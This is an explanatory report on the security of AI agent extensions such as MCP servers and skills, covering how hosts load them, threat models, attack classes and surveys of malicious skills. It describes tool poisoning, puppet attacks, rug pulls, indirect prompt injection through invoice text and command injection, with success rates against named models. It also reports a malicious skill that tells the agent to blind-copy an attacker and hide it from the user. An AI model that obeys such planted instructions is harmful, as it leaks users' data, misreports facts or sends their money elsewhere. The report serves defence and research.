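# Runtime security controls for AI agent tool extensions, and when defences arrive relative to adoption

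## What agent extensions are and how an agent loads them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action, reads the outcome and chooses again. The model only produces text. A second program, the host, keeps the conversation, passes it to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and the coding agent Claude Code are all hosts. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a file's location. The host runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Without tools, the user has to carry out the actions. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model that lists the steps while a person opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email.

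An extension is any third-party component that gives an agent abilities beyond the tools built into its host. It may be an MCP server, a skill or a plugin. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for messages between the two. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent reads and follows when a task requires them. "Plugin" is a looser term for a package that a host installs to gain a feature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats plugins and MCP servers as separate things to build, and offers a plugin that guides developers through building a server. People find extensions in registries, which are public catalogues also called stores, directories or marketplaces.

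*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces this arrangement to 2023, when OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT and function calling, a structured way for a model to request an outside operation. Each platform still had its own format, so connecting M hosts to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that each host and each tool would need to implement only one protocol, reducing the work to roughly M + N implementations. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. That month it also transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, the main MCP development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context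 Protocol release notice (2026).

The newer forms lack protections that ChatGPT plugins had. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it, the plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, and a manifest limited each plugin to declared operations. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. Neither MCP nor the major skill marketplaces require a review, and both MCP servers and skills can run code on the user's machine.

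### From publication to approval

Suppose a developer writes an extension that reads invoices. It is an MCP server with a single tool, `read_invoice`, which takes the location of a PDF and returns the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank account. The developer can offer it as a local server, which users download from a package index such as npm and run themselves, or as a remote server, which runs on the developer's machines and answers requests over the internet. The developer alone decides what the program does and how its description is worded. At publication, no model has read that description and no code has run on a user's computer.

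A bookkeeper then finds the invoice reader in a registry or a source-code repository and reads its listing, which gives a name, a description and perhaps a download count. Some registries set conditions for entry. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a short guide for developers, directs organisations to its Connectors Directory, which has review requirements for submissions. A developer who distributes a server through a source-code repository does not have to meet such requirements.

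Installing the local version means adding a command to the host's configuration. According to a guide from the hosting company Railway, the host launches the program, exchanges messages with it and shuts it down when the session ends. The invoice reader's code therefore starts running before the model has called any tool. It runs on the bookkeeper's computer, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance warns that such servers have the same privileges as the host's MCP client, the component that communicates with the server. Installing the remote version means entering an address and usually signing in, and none of the server's code reaches the bookkeeper's computer.

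With a remote server, whose permissions apply depends on the account the server uses to reach the outside service. In Anthropic's guide, each person signs in to a connector individually, so the server acts through that person's own account and its permissions mirror their access. But Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol does not inherently tell a server which user a request came from. A server that uses one shared account with broad permissions can therefore do things for a junior clerk that the clerk is not allowed to do.

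The next step is the user's approval. Hosts that offered one-click installation could at first run an embedded command without showing it to anyone, a weakness that a Model Context Protocol proposal was meant to fix. The security guidance now requires these hosts to display the exact command in full, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit consent. The bookkeeper sees a line that names a program to fetch and start, but not the program's code or the tool description that the model will read next.

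### Loading, calling and updating

Once the server is running, the host requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the values the tool accepts and their types. The host merges the tools from all connected servers into one list and gives it to the model, as the worked example in the Model Context Protocol documentation shows. The model's context now contains the description of `read_invoice`, the descriptions of every other server's tools and the bookkeeper's requests, but not the server's code. In older versions of the protocol, the host and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and features. The July 2026 revision dropped the handshake and put this information in each request. It also lets hosts keep a copy of the tool list for a stated time.

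The bookkeeper asks which bills fall due this week. The model uses the question and the tool descriptions to pick `read_invoice`, then writes a call with the file's location. The host intercepts the call, sends it to the right server and waits. On the local version, the program opens the PDF with the bookkeeper's permissions. On the remote version, the call must send the document, or a link to it, to the developer's machines. Every MCP call passes through the host before it reaches a server, so the host is a natural place to block calls. For remote servers, the 2026 revision also puts the tool's name in each message's header, so a gateway (a network checkpoint between host and server) can allow or refuse a call without reading the message body.

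Whether anybody checks the call depends on the host. The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification recommended that a human be able to refuse any tool call, and the current Model Context Protocol specification repeats the wording. Both use "should", which in technical standards marks advice that an implementer may depart from for good reason, whereas "must" marks a requirement. Hosts may also use labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations gives the example of a host that automatically approves a tool if a trusted server has marked it as read-only, but asks for confirmation if the tool is marked "destructive". The server's author writes these labels, so the specification requires hosts to distrust the labels unless they trust the server.

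The tool returns its result as text or structured data, and the host adds it to the context. The model then reads the supplier and the amount, along with any other text from the invoice that the tool passes on. The specification requires servers to sanitise their output, but this helps little if the server itself can't be trusted. It recommends, but does not require, validating results on the receiving side before the model gets them and keeping a log of tool use.

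Some weeks later the developer releases a new version with a second tool, `pay_invoice`. The protocol allows a server's tool list to change, and a server can notify hosts that have asked for such notices. In the documentation's sample code, the host then fetches the new list and gives it to the model without an approval step, though a real host may well add one.

Schneider notes that the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time without any action from the user. A local server needs a package update, but this may happen silently. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, summarising a white paper from the security vendor Noma Security, servers set to the "latest" version fetch new packages every time an agent loads them.

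### The same extension as a skill

The developer could have packaged the invoice reader as a skill instead. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in plain prose. The invoice skill might tell the agent to run a bundled script, `extract.py`, on any PDF the user mentions and to list the results by due date. The developer doesn't have to define a schema or keep a server running. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) presents skills as the way to fill a gap that MCP had left, in which agents had connections and capabilities but often lacked the expertise to do a particular job well.

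A host loads a skill in stages to save context space. At startup the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, which the Agent Skills documentation puts at about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When the model matches a request to a description, it reads the full instructions, for which the documentation recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens. It reads other files only if the task needs them. When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it from the command line and, as Li and colleagues note, receives the script's output in its context but not the source code.

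The host determines where the script runs and with what rights. Li and colleagues report that a skill on Anthropic's cloud interface runs inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, while the same skill under Claude Code runs with the user's full local privileges. Claude Code now has optional modes that isolate files and network. The skill format has a field where an author can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. A bookkeeper who reads the field before installing a skill therefore cannot tell from the skill alone whether the field will restrict anything.

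Noma Security's paper distinguishes MCP servers from skills mainly by what a defender can observe. An MCP call is a discrete event, so a defender can record the values sent and the response returned. With a skill, a defender can record that the agent loaded it and can often see the resulting action, such as a deleted file or a sent email, but can only guess which sentence in the instructions led to it. The difference is real but less clear-cut than it sounds. A log of MCP calls covers only what passes between host and server, and a local server can do other things on the machine. MCP tool descriptions, like skill instructions, are prose in the model's context, and can influence how it uses tools from other servers. The commands that a skill prompts the agent to run also still go through the host, which can record and refuse them like any others.

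### Why text can act as a command, and with how much access

Ordinary software keeps instructions apart from data. Li and colleagues give the example of a parameterised database query, where the query and the user's values travel through separate channels, so the database never treats a customer's name as part of the query. A language model has no second channel, so the bookkeeper's request, the description of `read_invoice`, the body of a skill and the small print of an invoice all reach it as text in one context. The model infers from wording and position which parts to act on. If the invoice contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address, the model may treat it as part of the job. When a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, this is called prompt injection.

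*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) traces the weakness in MCP to the same mixture, in which context, metadata and executable instructions are not strongly isolated from one another. Typed calls help somewhat, because the host can reject a call to `read_invoice` that lacks a file location. Li and colleagues credit MCP with a partial boundary between data and instructions for this reason, but they find no such boundary in skills, where a third party's text is supposed to direct the agent. They place an active skill's instructions at the level of the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's messages, and nothing there marks the skill's text as untrusted. Models vary in how far they obey a skill's instructions that conflict with the user's request.

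The damage an injected instruction can do is limited by what the system's components have the power to do, and extensions often have a lot of power. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the user who starts it. The schema of `read_invoice` limits what the model can send to the server, but not what the server's code can do. Without a sandbox, a local invoice reader can open the bookkeeper's email archive and saved passwords as well as PDFs.

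Li and colleagues state the mismatch formally for skills. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent and D the set that a skill declares. The user approves the skill based on D, but the approval grants all of A. The difference, A \ D, is the set of actions that the skill can use without declaring them. For the invoice skill, D might be "read PDFs in this folder and run `extract.py`", while A includes every file, network connection and command the host can reach. One approval also carries over to later sessions, and even to later versions of the skill's text.

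### Admission checks and runtime controls

Defences can act at two points in this sequence. An admission check inspects an extension before a registry lists it, a user installs it or a host loads it. Examples include a registry's scan of the invoice reader's package and the bookkeeper's own look through SKILL.md. A runtime control acts while the extension is loaded or running, whatever the earlier inspection found. It could be a sandbox that keeps the invoice reader away from saved passwords, a prompt that appears before `pay_invoice` sends money, or a gateway that blocks the call.

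The Model Context Protocol architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, so a user's protection depends heavily on which host they run. An admission check can examine one version of the invoice reader thoroughly, but a server set to fetch the latest release may be running different code the next day. A runtime control applies to whatever code is running, but only at the point where the control is placed. For example, a confirmation prompt on tool calls will not appear when a local server copies a file at startup, because the model has not called a tool.

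## Who can attack an agent through its extensions

A threat model specifies what a system must protect, what an attacker can do, which parts the defender trusts and which dangers are out of scope. Claims about a security control mean little without one. For example, a sandbox may keep a malicious invoice-reading extension away from saved passwords, but it will not stop a legitimate one from passing on a forged bank account number.

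### Assets, attackers and trusted parts

The bookkeeper's assets include everything the agent can read, such as invoices, email and saved passwords. They also include money once the invoice reader gains its `pay_invoice` tool. Correct answers are an asset too, since a wrong account number can cost as much as a stolen password. The agent's later behaviour also needs protection, because some hosts load files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at startup as standing guidance. Li and colleagues point out that a skill that can write to these files can change what the agent does in sessions that never use the skill, and that the change remains after the user deletes the skill.

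The security goals follow from the assets. Private data should go only where the bookkeeper has allowed, the agent should act only within the bookkeeper's request, and its results should be accurate and available when needed. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of tests for attacks on MCP, writes such goals as logical conditions on a user's prompt p, a tool t and the tool's response r, which makes it clear which goal an attack defeats. Verified(t) fails if an update makes a trusted tool harmful. Tool poisoning defeats ¬Violates(p, t, r), the condition that the three together break no safety constraint. But a host can detect a violation only if it has information about what the user wanted, and a request like "which bills fall due this week?" provides little of it.

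Li and colleagues list what an attacker can do with skills, and most of these abilities also apply to MCP servers. The attacker can publish under any identity, change an extension after people have installed it, register package names, control web pages that an extension fetches, and inflate download counts. The attacker may also take over a legitimate publisher's account. But the attacker cannot alter the model or its training data, break cryptography, or force anyone to install a particular extension.

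Publishing an extension takes little effort. For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted a test server with a disguised function and a README that openly described the server as a simulation of malicious behaviour. The registries Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama all listed it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. The disguised function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that checks for harmful operations would not have flagged it, but anyone who read the README would have seen the warning.

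Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, assume that the language model, the runtime and the operating system function correctly, to isolate the dangers that come from skills. Song and colleagues also assume that the agent works as designed, but add that its design lets attackers manipulate it through anything a server sends. Song and colleagues' wording fits the problem better, because a model that obeys an instruction in an invoice has not malfunctioned the way a crashed program has.

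Li and colleagues exclude attacks on the model itself, flaws in the operating system or the agent's runtime, and break-ins at the model's provider. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers the company's own product, also excludes weaknesses in the underlying model. Even if a defence built on such a threat model works as promised, an attacker can still get in through an excluded weakness. The five cases below also assume an honest user, although Hou and colleagues count malicious users as a type of attacker.

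### A malicious publisher

If the invoice reader's developer intends harm from the start, the simplest attack is through code. Without a sandbox, a local server can copy saved passwords as soon as the host starts it, without involving the model. A skill can do the same through a bundled script. Li and colleagues describe a skill that researchers at Cato CTRL built as a demonstration. It was presented as a GIF converter, but its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning ordinary output to the model.

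The developer can also attack through text, by placing a hostile instruction in a tool's description or other metadata, which is called tool poisoning. Song and colleagues describe how, in MCP, the host gives the model the full description but may show the user only a simplified version. The attacker opens with an accurate summary of the tool and puts the hostile instruction underneath, and the model reads both as guidance on how to use the tool. In the researchers' example, a search tool's description tells the model to read a secret key and include it in the search. The user approves what looks like a search, and the call sends the key to the attacker's server.

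A poisoned description of `read_invoice` might similarly get the model to attach the contents of another file to each call. This can work even if the server is remote, because an agent with another tool that reads files can fetch the file and send it.

A malicious skill author can put instructions in the main body of SKILL.md or in the short description in its header. Because the host loads every description at startup, instructions there can affect the agent even if it never activates the skill. Li and colleagues observe that a reviewer who studies the body and skims the header has focused on the less consequential part.

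Song and colleagues' tests of tool poisoning included a cryptocurrency price tool whose description told the model to report prices 10% too low. Across five models, with 30 attempts on each, the attack succeeded 64% of the time on average, and the models explicitly refused in 8% of attempts. Success ranged from 10% for LLaMA3.1-70B to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute LLaMA's low figure mainly to its poor use of tools, since it seldom recognised the attack. The results show that the attack works, but they are weak evidence of today's success rates because newer models have replaced all five.

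People did not do much better at spotting malicious servers. In the same study, 20 participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a simulated registry of 13, four of them malicious. They chose about three on average, and 15 participants chose at least one malicious server. Picking three at random would include a malicious server about 71% of the time, so the participants' 75% suggests their judgement gave them little protection. The researchers then told participants that four servers were malicious and asked them to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none.

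A malicious publisher writes the description that others trust. The bookkeeper relies on it when deciding whether to install the extension, and the model relies on it when deciding whether to call a tool.

### An honest publisher with a hijacked release

In this case the invoice reader's developer is honest, but an attacker steals the password to the developer's package account and publishes a harmful version. It reaches existing users as a routine update, so, as Li and colleagues note, the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into a new installation. The update inherits the developer's reputation and the bookkeeper's earlier approval. If the attacker also has the signing key, it will carry a valid signature.

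An attacker can compromise the release without access to the developer's account. MCP servers often rely on libraries that volunteers maintain, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that a compromised library can bring a backdoor into a server. Li and colleagues describe a version of this attack that inspection at installation cannot detect. A skill's script requests a library without naming an exact version, the attacker publishes a harmful version after the review, and the script fetches it the next time it runs.

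Li and colleagues also describe an attack in which a language model helping to write a script invents a plausible name for a library that doesn't exist. An attacker who registers the name can then supply the code. Hou and colleagues found unofficial installers that set up MCP servers for users who would struggle with the configuration, and warn that attackers can use such installers to distribute altered packages.

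An update attack, or rug pull, can come from a malicious publisher or from someone who hijacks an honest developer's release. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, defines a rug pull as a harmful change that a tool's provider makes after the user has consented. A hijacker's update may look the same to the host. After a hijack, an honest developer can warn users, withdraw the release and publish a clean one, while a malicious publisher has no reason to do so. Even a quick withdrawal may leave copies behind. In one campaign cited by Li and colleagues, hosting platforms removed malicious skills within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained on mirror sites and users' machines.

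The bookkeeper was right to trust this developer. The failure was in the release channel, which is the set of accounts, libraries and installers that the developer's work reaches the user through.

### An honest but vulnerable extension

An attacker can exploit a mistake in an extension's code even when the developer means well and nobody has tampered with the release. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents, points out that an MCP server is ordinary code with ordinary flaws. One is command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command. `read_invoice` accepts a file's location, and if the developer inserted that text directly into a command line, a specially crafted location could make the program run something else. If the developer forgot to confine the tool to the invoice folder, a call could also read private files elsewhere. The tool's schema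 would not block a harmful location in either case, because the location is still text, as the schema requires.

The attacker needs a way to deliver the harmful input. If a server is open to the internet, the attacker may be able to send it directly. MCPSecBench includes an attack called MCP rebinding, which makes an internal server reachable from outside. With a local invoice reader, the attacker can hide an instruction in a document to make the model call the tool with the harmful value. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of internet-facing servers, calls a misconfigured MCP server an "amplifier" because it can turn influence over text into actions on a machine. The assessment also describes a flaw in how servers divide long lists into pages. An attacker can manipulate the marker that requests the next page to reach files outside the list. Existing security tools do not test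 for this flaw.

Some vulnerable servers mishandle credentials. When the bookkeeper signs in to a remote server, the server receives a token, a digital credential that represents the bookkeeper's permission. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns that a server may accept a token issued for a different service and forward it to a third service, which may then treat the token as if the server had already checked it. This can create what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. The guidance forbids this forwarding.

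A vulnerable invoice reader comes from a publisher and a release channel that both deserve the bookkeeper's trust, but its code has a flaw that lets it do things its author never intended.

### Hostile content from an honest extension

A supplier can attack an agent by sending the bookkeeper a PDF with an instruction in its small print. The invoice reader correctly extracts the text, including the instruction, and returns it to the agent. The supplier doesn't need to publish anything, steal a password or find a bug.

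This form of prompt injection is called indirect because the attacker's text reaches the model through content that a tool retrieves. Because the agent works in a loop, an instruction in an invoice can affect what the agent does next, as well as what it reports. Song and colleagues trace the text from an outside resource, through a tool's result and back into the agent's planning, where it may trigger calls to other tools. They add that an attacker can hide the text well enough that someone inspecting the source misses it.

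The possible harm depends on the agent's other tools. The instruction might make an agent with only `read_invoice` misreport an amount. An agent that can also send email might forward the customer list, and one with `pay_invoice` might send money.

In Song and colleagues' tests, hostile outside content succeeded in 81% of attempts on average, the highest rate of the three attacks they tried. Their category covers two situations. In the first, the attacker publishes a harmless-looking server that depends on a source the attacker controls, so removing the server ends the attack. In the second, the attacker plants text in a source that someone else's server already uses. For example, every invoice that a legitimate invoice-reading server opens could carry an attack.

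The bookkeeper relied on the model to treat the invoice as information rather than instructions, and the model failed to do so. Checking the invoice reader's publisher, release or code would find nothing wrong.

### One extension that steers another

The bookkeeper now adds a currency converter from a different publisher. Its description includes an instruction about payments. Since all tools share one list, the model reads this description while it prepares a call to `pay_invoice`, and the instruction leads it to enter the attacker's account number. The payment server receives a properly formed call from the bookkeeper's own host and sends the money. If the model never calls the converter, a log of tool calls will not include the attacker's extension.

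Song and colleagues call this a puppet attack, and HashiCorp uses the term tool shadowing for a malicious server that overrides a trusted server's tools. In Song and colleagues' tests, puppet attacks succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 90% of them. GPT-4o refused them all, but it followed hostile outside content 83% of the time. The paper's examples involve different kinds of harm, including a false price and a redirected transfer, so the gap between GPT-4o's two results may be partly due to the harm requested as well as the route of attack.

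An extension can also steer the agent into choosing it. Hou and colleagues give the example of a malicious tool named `send_email` that imitates a legitimate one. In their experiments, the client was more likely to select a tool whose description said it had priority over others, even when the tool was inferior. Badhe and Tiwari list similar tricks for skills, such as filling a description with keywords or publishing many variants of one malicious skill. These tricks work because a planner typically receives a skill's description but not its workflow.

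Badhe and Tiwari also include unsafe composition, in which individually harmless skills form a dangerous sequence. A skill that reads customer records and another that uploads files could together leak the records, even if both skills' developers are honest. All of these examples lack a boundary between extensions. The bookkeeper approved each extension for its own job, but the model plans with all of them in a single context.

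### How published threat models differ

The table compares four published models by how they organise attacks and what they leave out.

| Model | How it organises attacks | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Four phases of an MCP server's life: creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, with 16 activities | 16 scenarios under malicious developers, external attackers, malicious users and security flaws | Skills, which Anthropic introduced nine days after this version of the paper |
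| Song and colleagues | Nine steps in the exchange between user, host, model and server | Four attack classes: tool poisoning, puppet attacks, rug pulls and malicious external resources | Skills, honest servers with exploitable bugs, and a separate class for server code that does harm without the model |
| Li and colleagues | Four phases of a skill's life: creation, distribution, deployment and execution, crossed with three layers of attack | 19 scenarios in seven categories | Flaws in the model, runtime or operating system, and separate scenarios for ordinary bugs in scripts and for one skill steering another |
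| Badhe and Tiwari | Six stages of a skill's life: authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution and evolution | Attacks on the trust assumption at each stage | Failures of the model, runtime or operating system, and a separate class for hostile documents that an honest skill reads |

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of how thorough a threat model is. Li and colleagues separate scenarios by technique, so one technique with two harmful results counts once. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) lists almost forty threats in twelve categories and distinguishes older threats that AI makes worse from new ones. Li and colleagues also judge how feasible each remedy is, and leave only two of their 19 scenarios without a known route to mitigation. These are copies that survive after a malicious skill is removed, and hostile instructions that the skill's author writes into SKILL.md.

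A lifecycle shows when an attack enters, but not which component can stop it. The supplier's hostile instruction enters through the invoice, for example, but the supplier has no reason to block it, so the defence has to be somewhere else. *MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts attacks by the component responsible for stopping them and gives each attack a primary and a secondary point of defence. It finds that existing defences cluster around tools, while hosts, connections and registries have less protection, and suggests that defenders often choose the easiest controls to build. The MCP project's Security Interest Group has a shared threat model among its tasks, according to Model Context Protocol documentation.

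### The dispute over MCP's local transport

The host's configuration contains the command that starts a local MCP server. When the host and server communicate through standard input and output (the stdio transport), the official development kits run that command as a new process. In 2026 this led to a dispute over whether the threat model should treat the configuration as trusted. OX Security, which sells security products, called the arrangement a critical flaw in MCP's design in its report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, while Anthropic called it expected behaviour.

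OX Security's case rests on four premises:

1. The kits run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.
2. Outsiders can often influence the command, because developers connect it to web forms, network requests or files that an agent can edit.
3. The kits give developers no warning, and most developers are not security specialists, so many will repeat the mistake.
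4. Anthropic could protect all of them at once by changing the kits.

OX Security concludes from these premises that Anthropic should fix the design. It objects that MCP leaves security entirely to downstream developers, SecurityWeek reports.

The case for expected behaviour comes partly from Anthropic and partly from the MCP project:

1. The transport exists to start local programs. Cantina, a security firm, likewise describes stdio in the official kits as a mechanism for launching processes.
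2. A change to the configuration needs the user's explicit permission. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a statement from Anthropic that gives this as the reason why the behaviour is not a valid vulnerability.
3. A malicious local server can already execute code because the user has run it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says so, and adds that the transport is not a sandbox.
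4. Developers are responsible for securing the code they build on the kits. ITPro reports that Anthropic took this position in an updated security policy, which also advised caution with stdio.

The two sides agree about what the code does but disagree about who can write the command. When the bookkeeper adds the invoice reader on a personal computer, the person who approves the command also owns the machine, so Anthropic's premise about permission holds. But permission gives less protection in practice than in theory. In Song and colleagues' study, nine of the 20 participants admitted that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

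The premise fails on a shared web platform, where a remote user may supply a command that runs on the platform's machine. OX Security reports that it ran commands on six such platforms. The interface of one, Letta AI, offered only remote connections, but its server accepted a local one when the researchers altered the request. The company also reports an attack on the code editor Windsurf, in which the victim copied a prompt from a hostile website and the site then gave Windsurf an instruction that made the agent add a server to its configuration. The new command ran without further approval. OX Security lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable too, but says that only Windsurf required no user interaction.

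OX Security's weakest premise is that changing the kits would protect everyone. It proposed that developers either define a list of permitted commands for users to choose from or set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous. Its own test of Flowise, a tool for building agents, shows how a list can fail. Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, but the researchers got past the filter by giving an allowed program an option that runs other commands. A list would have to specify the permitted options as well as the programs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* makes the broader technical objection that filtering the command would either break the transport or move the harmful part one layer down.

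OX Security says it placed a harmless test submission in nine of the 11 registries it tried. This supports the case about malicious publishers but doesn't depend on the alleged flaw, because a malicious invoice reader from a registry would run under any launch rule that allows users to install third-party servers.

Anthropic's position is sound for a configuration that only the machine's owner can change, because anyone else who can write the launch command has already crossed the security boundary. If a web form, a remote user or the agent itself can write to the configuration, the host's developer has to treat it as untrusted input. OX Security has the better argument about defaults, because a flag would have made the danger visible in the code with very little work, even though it would not have stopped a careless developer. OX Security and the MCP project's guidance recommend a sandbox,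 which limits the damage when a hostile command gets through.

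## How common malicious and vulnerable extensions are

Surveys of public extensions have found 0.16%, 5.2%, 26.1% or 27.2% of them to be dangerous in some sense. The researchers were counting different things, so they disagree less than these figures suggest. Their findings fall under four labels, any of which could apply to the bookkeeper's invoice reader.

An extension has a risky ability if it can do something an attacker would find useful. `read_invoice` can open files, so it has a risky ability even if its code is flawless. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as the command injection described earlier. Malice is suspected when a scanner or reviewer flags something that looks deliberate, such as a script its author scrambled to make it unreadable, but nobody has established what it does or why it is there. Confirming malice requires observing the harm and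 ruling out an innocent explanation, for example by running the invoice reader on a machine with fake passwords and watching it send them to an address not listed in its documentation.

Some studies combine these labels. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), for example, uses a scanner with model judges and fixed rules to check for malicious and vulnerable behaviour at once.

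### Flaws and malice in public skills

The 26.1% is a rate of vulnerability, very broadly defined. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

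The team searched these skills with fixed rules for code patterns, such as a script that reads stored passwords, and with a set of scanners for suspicious text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read in full the 12,847 skills that either method had picked out and gave a verdict on each, and 8,126 skills were flagged. To check the system, two researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable ones. The system had caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged eight harmless skills. Allowing for such errors, the team estimates that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

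Liu, Wang and colleagues say their term "vulnerability" covers deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their method can't reliably tell these apart. Almost half of the flagged skills (3,985) had only low-severity problems, such as a script that installs a library without naming an exact version. Another 2,522 had medium-severity problems, which might be careless or hostile. The remaining 1,619, or 5.2% of all skills, had at least one high-severity pattern, which the researchers say strongly suggests malicious intent.

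The team's follow-up only partly supports that claim, so the 5.2% is best read as a rough measure of suspected malice. When the researchers read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear signs of intent in 23. One of the high-severity patterns is downloading a script from the internet and running it, which legitimate installers also do. The scanner also flagged 67% of security-testing skills, which are designed to look for passwords and probe systems. Of 60 flagged ones reviewed manually, about two-thirds were judged to be legitimate tools.

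The paper also reports that skills with scripts are 2.12 times "more likely" to be vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio. The rates were 40.6% with scripts and 24.2% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Because only 11.5% of skills included a script, avoiding scripts would still leave about four out of five flagged skills.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, returned to the same two marketplaces in January 2026 to look for malicious skills. From 98,380 skills, fixed rules and a language model that read the instructions picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. They found suspicious behaviour in 762 cases. Two researchers independently reviewed these cases and confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces later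 removed or de-indexed all 157.

The names of these skills revealed little about what they did. One labelled as a calculator opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. An email skill contained instructions for the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every message with several recipients, and not to mention it. Another was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that sent the user's files to an outside server. A single publisher used one template to make 85 of the 157 malicious skills, all imitating well-known brands, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

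The table shows how the rate depends on the label and the denominator. All the skills come from the same two marketplaces, one month apart.

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8,126 skills with any flagged pattern (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 31,132 skills after cleaning | 26.1% |
| 1,619 skills with a high-severity pattern (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 31,132 skills after cleaning | 5.2% |
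| 157 confirmed malicious skills (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 762 skills that behaved suspiciously when run | 20.6% |
| The same 157 | 4,287 candidates | 3.7% |
| The same 157 | 98,380 skills collected | 0.16% |

The same 157 skills can therefore be reported as "one in five" (157 ÷ 762) or "one in 627" (157 ÷ 98,380). For someone choosing a skill at random from these marketplaces, the relevant denominator is the whole collection of 98,380. Counting skills with any flagged pattern, rather than only those confirmed as malicious, gives a rate more than 160 times the lower one.

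The 0.16% rate is a lower bound, and it is hard to say how far the true rate exceeds it. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed because the harm took more than one session to appear. Scaled up, that adds about 78 skills and raises the rate to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, meaning code that waits for a condition that did not arise during the 60-second test. If all candidates with such triggers were malicious, the rate would exceed 4%. That is an extreme assumption, since dormant code may be unfinished or harmless, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the length of the test. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

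Both studies probably missed some malicious skills that platforms or users had already removed. The population they describe also changed quickly. A later count in 2026 included 12.6 times as many skills as the January collection.

### Abilities and flaws in MCP servers

The 27.2% figure is for MCP servers and comes from *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined how often ordinary tools have abilities that become dangerous in combination, not how often they have defects. To steal data through hostile content, an attacker needs one tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. Each tool can be harmless on its own, as in the unsafe composition described earlier.

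The team took 1,360 servers from three public lists, choosing only those that start with a single command. These servers offered 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, three reviewers checked its answers, and 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of the three abilities. The researchers then had Cursor call the tools, using planted files and fake secrets where they could, and reviewed the logs. This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers. The other tools aren't necessarily harmless, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others failed to run.

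Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three abilities, but people install more than one server. Zhao and colleagues' counts imply that five servers drawn at random from this sample have about a 5% chance of covering all three abilities between them, and ten have about a 21% chance. Real users don't choose at random, and many coding agents can already read files and fetch web pages without any added servers, so the chance is probably higher for those agents.

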